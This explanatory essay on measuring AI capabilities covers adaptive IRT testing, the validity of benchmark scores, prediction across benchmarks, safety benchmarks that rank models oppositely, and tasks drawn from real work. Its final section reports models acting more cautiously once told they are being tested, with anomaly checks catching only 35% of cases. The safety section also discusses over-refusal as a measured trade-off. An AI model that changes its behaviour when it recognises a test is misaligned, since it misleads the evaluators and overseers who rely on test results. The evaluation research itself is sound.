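In adaptive testing, which many standardised exams use, the next question depends on the answers so far. If an IRT model with discrimination *a* predicts that a language model has a chance *p* of answering a question correctly, the information the question gives about ability is

$$a^2p(1-p).$$

A question provides the most information when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A question with a 90% chance of success provides only 36% as much. An adaptive test therefore gives stronger models harder questions. Because the test avoids questions that are too easy or too hard for a model, the share it answers correctly is not an estimate of its benchmark score. The tester has to calculate that score from the item response theory (IRT) model.

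In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) used adaptive testing to predict a new model's performance on tasks it had not been tested on. They built the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), which contains 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted an IRT model with several ability dimensions to the answers of 55 language models and tested it on the other ten. At each step, the method chose the question that would most reduce the uncertainty in its predictions for the target tasks. Its average error in predicting accuracy on 112 held-out tasks was below 7 points after 16 questions and below 6 after 128.

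Some questions require far more tokens than others. For GPT-4o, an average question from a set of puzzles about faulty tables required 60 times as many tokens as an MMLU question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each question's expected information by the number of tokens it usually required. This reduced the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing the questions that required the fewest tokens, regardless of information, did not work well.

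These predictions go beyond recovering the score on a known benchmark, but the held-out tasks were new only to the ten test models. The other 55 models had already answered the questions in those tasks, so the method could use their results to estimate the questions' difficulty. The test models were also generally similar to the past ones because the splits were random. The main analysis excluded reasoning models. For a much stronger model, the most informative questions might be those that no past model could solve, and past results can't be used to estimate precisely how hard those questions are.

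### From the subset to the population

All these methods treat earlier results on the benchmark's questions as the standard of accuracy. For generalized accuracy, the error has another part. If *ŝ* is the estimate from the subset, *s*_B the full benchmark score and *s*_P the generalized accuracy, then

$$\hat s-s_P=(\hat s-s_B)+(s_B-s_P).$$

Researchers can check how closely a subset's score matches the full benchmark's score by running the whole benchmark. A close match does not show that the benchmark itself is representative, which depends on how its makers chose the questions. A subset of GPQA-Diamond that reproduced every model's score exactly would also reproduce any distortion caused by the filter the benchmark's makers used.

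In one test of generalization, Yauney and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, selected questions from one half, and checked how well they predicted model rankings on the other. These questions worked about as reliably as questions selected from the whole benchmark. But both halves came from the same collection, so the test could not detect bias in how the makers built it.

If a model answers 80% of 99 randomly selected GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points when estimating its accuracy on all 198 questions. The standard error is 4.0 points when estimating its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, even if the 198 are treated as a random sample from that population.

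## From test questions to capability

Even an exact figure for generalized accuracy on questions like GPQA-Diamond's would leave open how well the model does on other science tests, and whether it can reason about science at all. Freiesleben and Zezulka take a method for checking such claims from psychological testing. In this approach, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score and not to the test, so the same score can support a narrow conclusion and fail to support a broad one. They write the reasoning as

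$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I ,$$

where *M*(*F*) stands for the scores of a set of models *F*, *A* for the assumptions and *I* for the conclusion. The scores and assumptions together must imply the conclusion. A researcher states the conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, looks for evidence for and against each one, and then narrows the conclusion to fit the evidence. Broader conclusions need more assumptions, and any of them can fail.

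### Steps from a score to a capability

Freiesleben and Zezulka give a set of conditions for each step. Together, the conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones may be enough for a modest conclusion.

| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would score about the same on new questions of the same kind | The questions are independent of the model; they are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
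| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up across related problems and data; scores under one metric are informative about scores under others |
| Conceptualization | It would score about the same on the task that the benchmarks stand for | The benchmark captures the essential parts of the task; the data represent its full range; the metric reflects success at it |

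Researchers can test extrapolation by running models on other benchmarks, whereas conceptualization depends mostly on arguments about what the task involves. ImageNet's main contest shows how a metric can fall short, because it counted a program as right if any of its five guesses was the correct label. For a photo of a miniature schnauzer, a program could get full marks by guessing a miniature schnauzer, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan.

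Nobody can directly observe a capability such as scientific reasoning, so to measure it researchers also need a theory that explains what it is and how it relates to other capabilities. They then need test questions that represent the behaviour the theory links to it. Freiesleben and Zezulka doubt that anyone yet understands language models well enough to supply such a theory.

### The steps applied to GPQA-Diamond

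GPT 5 Mini's 80% on GPQA-Diamond only partly meets the conditions for generalization. The questions are public, so outsiders cannot rule out that the model trained on them. There are only 198 questions, and they are not a random sample. At most, the score supports the claim that the model would get roughly 74% to 86% of further questions right, if those questions came from the same writers and filtering process, and if the model had not seen either set before.

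Models that do well on GPQA-Diamond probably also tend to do well on other benchmarks. But we clearly can't extrapolate the 80% itself, since the same model can score 30% on one test and 95% on another.

The choice of metric also matters, because someone who needs consistent answers can't tell from average accuracy whether a model will give them. Suppose one model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, while another always gets the same 80% of questions right and fails the rest. Both average 80% accuracy. But if a question counts only when the model gets it right on all 16 attempts, the first model scores about 3% and the second still scores 80%.

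Conceptualization is the weakest step. GPQA-Diamond consists of self-contained problems in three sciences, each with one correct option out of four. It omits other parts of scientists' work, such as deciding which questions are worth asking, designing experiments and interpreting messy data. Psychologists call such gaps construct underrepresentation. The opposite problem, construct irrelevance, occurs when something other than the capability affects the score, such as skill at eliminating implausible options. The scores therefore support a conclusion about success on difficult written science problems with known answers, which is useful but much narrower than a conclusion about scientific reasoning in general.

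### Predicting one benchmark from others

The claim that GPQA-Diamond scores are informative about other benchmarks has held up well. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores and built a program called BenchPress to predict the rest.

BenchPress converts percentages to log-odds and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. If *x̄* is the average of all the converted scores, *x̄*ₘ the average for model *m* and *x̄*_b the average for benchmark *b*, the prediction is

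$$\hat x_{mb}=\bar x+(\bar x_m-\bar x)+(\bar x_b-\bar x)+u_{m1}v_{b1}+u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

The terms in brackets allow for strong models and easy benchmarks. The last two terms adjust for models that do unusually well or badly on certain kinds of benchmark. BenchPress estimates the *u* and *v* values from the known scores.

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 percentage points. They conclude that two numbers per model largely determine its scores on all the benchmarks, because methods limited to two factors predicted hidden scores best. BenchPress itself uses three numbers per model, the two *u* values and the model's average.

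They also searched for a small set of benchmarks that would best predict the others. The search picked GPQA-Diamond first in all four versions they tried. Adding Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, a programming contest rating and a set of abstract puzzles brought the median error down to 3.93 points. This figure somewhat understates the error, because they chose the benchmarks using the same scores they later tested the predictions on, and they counted the scores on the five chosen benchmarks as predictions with zero error.

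Counting known scores this way matters more in the test on new models. For each of 27 models, BenchPress used only older models' results and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. If a model has 25 scores and BenchPress receives ten of them, ten of the 25 errors are zero by construction, so the median is only the third-smallest of the other 15. The typical error on scores that BenchPress had to predict must have been larger than 2.57 points.

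Predicted scores ordered 92.1% of model pairs correctly when the two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points. Across all pairs without a tie, they ordered 83.8% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Benchmarks on a common scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a simpler description with just one number per model. They give each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *α*_b:

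$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big).$$

This is the two-parameter IRT formula with whole benchmarks in place of questions. It can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with the difficulty of WinoGrande set to 0. The estimated capability was 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts a score of 39% for GPT-4o and 79% for GPT-5.

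For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variance on average. The capabilities also predicted the time horizons that METR measures, which are separate from the benchmark scores. They explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA-Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Part of this agreement is expected, because any two measures that improve with each new generation of models will be correlated.

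The prediction errors differed by model family. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The scale also depends on which benchmarks exist. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions were the same. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

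### What the correlations could mean

Scores on different benchmarks may rise together because models have a general capability, because the benchmarks use similar kinds of questions, or because developers train for the same tests.

The best evidence for a general capability is that scores correlate across subjects. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that 131 of the 133 benchmarks in their data were positively correlated with the main factor. They also tried predicting each benchmark's scores with every other benchmark in its category hidden, so that mathematics scores, for example, were predicted without other mathematics tests. The prediction errors did not measurably increase, so shared subject matter seems to explain little of the correlation.

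The models in the collection also differ enormously, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.5, and this makes the correlations look more useful than they are for choosing between similar models. Suppose each benchmark score is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that benchmark, and the specific parts are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the general part has standard deviation *g*, the correlation between two benchmarks is

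$$\frac{g^2}{g^2+5^2}.$$

On the same benchmarks, the correlation is 0.90 in a varied collection of models with *g* = 15 but only 0.26 among leading models with *g* = 3, so a buyer comparing the top few models can't rely on a correlation calculated from 84 models of all sizes.

The form of the questions sometimes matters. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applies a standard check from psychology, which requires two tests of the same concept to agree more closely than tests of different concepts, even if their formats differ. Its capability benchmarks often failed this check. Pairs with the same label, such as reasoning, often ranked the 53 models no more similarly than pairs with different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge. This could be because one general capability drives all the scores or because the labels describe the questions poorly. Some benchmarks that shared a task structure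 or scoring format agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept, which a general capability alone would not explain.

BBQ is designed to test social bias, but it may measure something else. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. Recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so readers could mistake better reasoning for lower bias.

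Training can make model rankings differ from one benchmark to another. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. The rankings differed noticeably for the models as released, but agreed much better after every model was trained on the task. Training can also make rankings more alike if the developers with the most resources prepare for all the well-known benchmarks. Readers cannot separate this effect from general capability using published scores, because the companies that prepare this way also tend to have the more capable models. A test that no developer had anticipated would be more informative. For now, "general capability" is a reasonable name for a strong statistical pattern whose cause remains uncertain.

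### Benchmarks that rank models in opposite orders

Two benchmarks can share a label, such as "safety", and still rank models very differently. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and used IRT to estimate each model's ability on each one. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give higher scores for refusing harmful requests, and their ability estimates correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that scored higher on those two tended to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard.

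An average over these benchmarks can rise just because a model refuses more often. Suppose a model scores 80% on all three, and its developer then makes it more cautious. Its scores rise to 95% on the two benchmarks that test whether it refuses harmful requests, and fall to 60% on the one that tests whether it answers harmless ones. The average rises to 83%, but if the two behaviours counted equally, the score would fall to 77.5%. Whether the model appears to have improved therefore depends on how many benchmarks happen to exist for each behaviour.

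One factor explained 47% of the variance between models across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues interpret the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. They caution that these names only summarise which benchmarks grouped together, and that they could not firmly determine from their data whether there are two factors or three.

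### Scores relative to a target distribution

Researchers disagree about what a benchmark score can measure beyond the benchmark's own questions. Some argue that a score has meaning only relative to a stated target distribution, because a different mix of questions can reverse a ranking. Romero and colleagues extend this argument to comparisons with people, where whether a model is "human-level" depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks and on which people took the test. This partly explains why headlines about human-level performance contradict one another.

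The main practical objection is that few users know their target distribution, and it changes as they discover what a model can do. A general-purpose model also serves people with very different needs, and nobody can build a benchmark for each of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that users need scores abstract enough to be informative about many tasks. Correlations between benchmarks suggest this is possible to some extent, since GPQA-Diamond scores help predict scores on tests with quite different questions. The position is therefore right that accuracy always depends on the mix of questions, but too strict if it means that a score on one mix is uninformative about any other.

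### Ability independent of the question mix

Zhou and colleagues, who developed ADeLe, hold that a model's performance depends on the mix of questions but its ability does not. They plot the model's success rate against the level of one demand, using only questions where no other demand has a higher level, and fit a logistic curve. They define the model's ability on that demand as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

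Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 on their scale for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of about 3,800 questions correctly. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 questions at level 5, the model's accuracy would drop below 40%. Its success rate at each level would stay the same, so the curve and the ability of 4.3 would not change.

IRT also separates ability from the mix of questions, but Zhou and colleagues object that its results change as new AI models join the comparison. For example, Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe one study that found three factors behind the scores of 29 models and another that found a single dominant factor behind the scores of 591. The change of models may not be the only reason for the difference, because the studies also used different benchmarks. Unlike IRT results, the ability scores ADeLe gives a model do not depend on which other models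 took the test.

However, ability in this sense is independent only of how many questions there are at each level. Suppose the questions at level 5 are half chemistry and half astronomy, and a model gets 20% of the chemistry questions and 60% of the astronomy questions right. Its success rate at that level is 40%. If there were nine chemistry questions for every astronomy question, the rate would be 24%, and the estimated ability would fall. The method works only if questions at the same level are interchangeable, which is the exchangeability problem on a smaller scale. A company also can't work out from an ability of 4.3 alone how often the model will succeed at the company's tasks, because that depends on how demanding the tasks are. The company still has to supply a target distribution, although it can combine the same ability profile with many different distributions.

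Some evidence suggests that estimated abilities generalize better than average scores. For several benchmarks that test models as agents, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared both measures with the models' results from other sources. Estimated ability agreed more closely with the outside results on every benchmark. But those results were also benchmark scores, so the comparison does not show that estimated ability is a better guide to real work.

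### Rankings without absolute scores

Moritz Hardt, Olawale Salaudeen and others defend a more modest use of benchmarks, which is to rank models, arguing that rankings carry over to new settings even though scores do not. Image recognition experiments support them. Besides the replication of ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of 16 models in which ImageNet scores predicted the ranking on other image tasks almost perfectly. Salaudeen and Hardt also trained six well-known model architectures from scratch on ImageNot, an alternative dataset with different images. The improvements from one architecture to the next were similar on both datasets. Stable rankings may be enough to track whether new methods are better than old ones.

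Rankings can also carry over from artificial to real data for programs that process text. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 text embedding models on an artificial library catalogue and on two collections of real texts. The rankings were similar for all four types of task, by a standard the study set before running three of the four.

The objections concern how widely this evidence applies. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) cites studies in which accuracy on an original test was unrelated or inversely related to accuracy on a new one. It also cites evidence that rankings are stable only when all the models were trained on the same data. That condition held in much of the ImageNet research but does not hold for language models from competing companies.

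*BenchBrowser* (2026) found cases where model rankings did not carry over from one set of questions to another. It retrieved questions that seemed relevant to a task and compared how models ranked on them with how they ranked on the task's own test set. The agreement was often poor, and sometimes close to zero or negative. Small sample size could not explain this, because equally small samples from the test set itself agreed much better. *BenchBrowser* suggests that the retrieved questions reflected a different definition of the task or were marked by different rules. Together with the safety benchmarks, these results show that rankings carry over between some tests and not others, so researchers have to check each case.

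Even a reliable ranking cannot show whether the best model is good enough. A hospital that wants to automate a task needs to know how often the model makes mistakes, not just how it ranks against other models.

### Tasks from real work

Evaluators can build test questions from useful work instead of arguing that exam questions represent it. For GDPval, OpenAI took the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product, chose 44 occupations that mostly involve computer work, and had experienced professionals write tasks based on their own jobs. This sampling frame omits manual work, smaller sectors and other countries. It also has no list of tasks within each occupation from which to draw at random. Professionals are likely to favour tasks they can explain in a single brief, which would underrepresent work that depends on confidential files or repeated discussions with colleagues.

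*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) matches existing benchmark questions to the demands of real tasks. The target distribution for its battery of about 20,000 questions gives a weight of 0.7 to the demands observed in real tasks and 0.3 to an even spread over all demand levels. With five levels, a level that makes up 2% of real demands would get 7.4% of the questions. This provides enough hard questions to measure performance on rare but demanding work, and an analyst can reduce their weight afterwards to recover the real mix. The battery omits two abilities, one of them remembering to carry out a plan later, because the models that rated the questions disagreed about how much each question required them. A question can also match a job's demands without including the job's documents, software and interruptions.

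*K-Bench* (2026) tests nine models on requests that people made to AI agents for scientific work. Such requests reflect actual use better than exam questions do, but they leave out tasks that people did not think to ask for or assumed an agent would fail at. Three language models graded the 1,602 results. They ranked the nine models in nearly the same order, with an agreement of 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their average marks differed by as much as a point. Two graders put two models above 8, which the marking guide describes as a reference point, and the third put none there. Using real requests therefore did not make the absolute scores as consistent as the rankings. *K-Bench* suggests that marking criteria written by experts for each request would be a better basis for absolute scores.

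### Models that recognise a test

All these inferences assume that a model answers a test question as it would answer the same request from a user. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that this assumption can fail. They added an instruction to HarmBench telling the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every question, the median estimated ability rose by 1.69 on the log-odds scale. An increase of that size would raise the chance of a refusal on a typical question from 50% to 84%.

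A check for unusual patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, caught only 35% of these cases, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher score. Comparing the results with the model's earlier ones caught 84%, but this would not help if the model had recognised the earlier tests too. Because the models were following an instruction, the experiment shows that test behaviour can differ greatly from ordinary behaviour, but not how often models that recognise a test change their answers without being instructed to.
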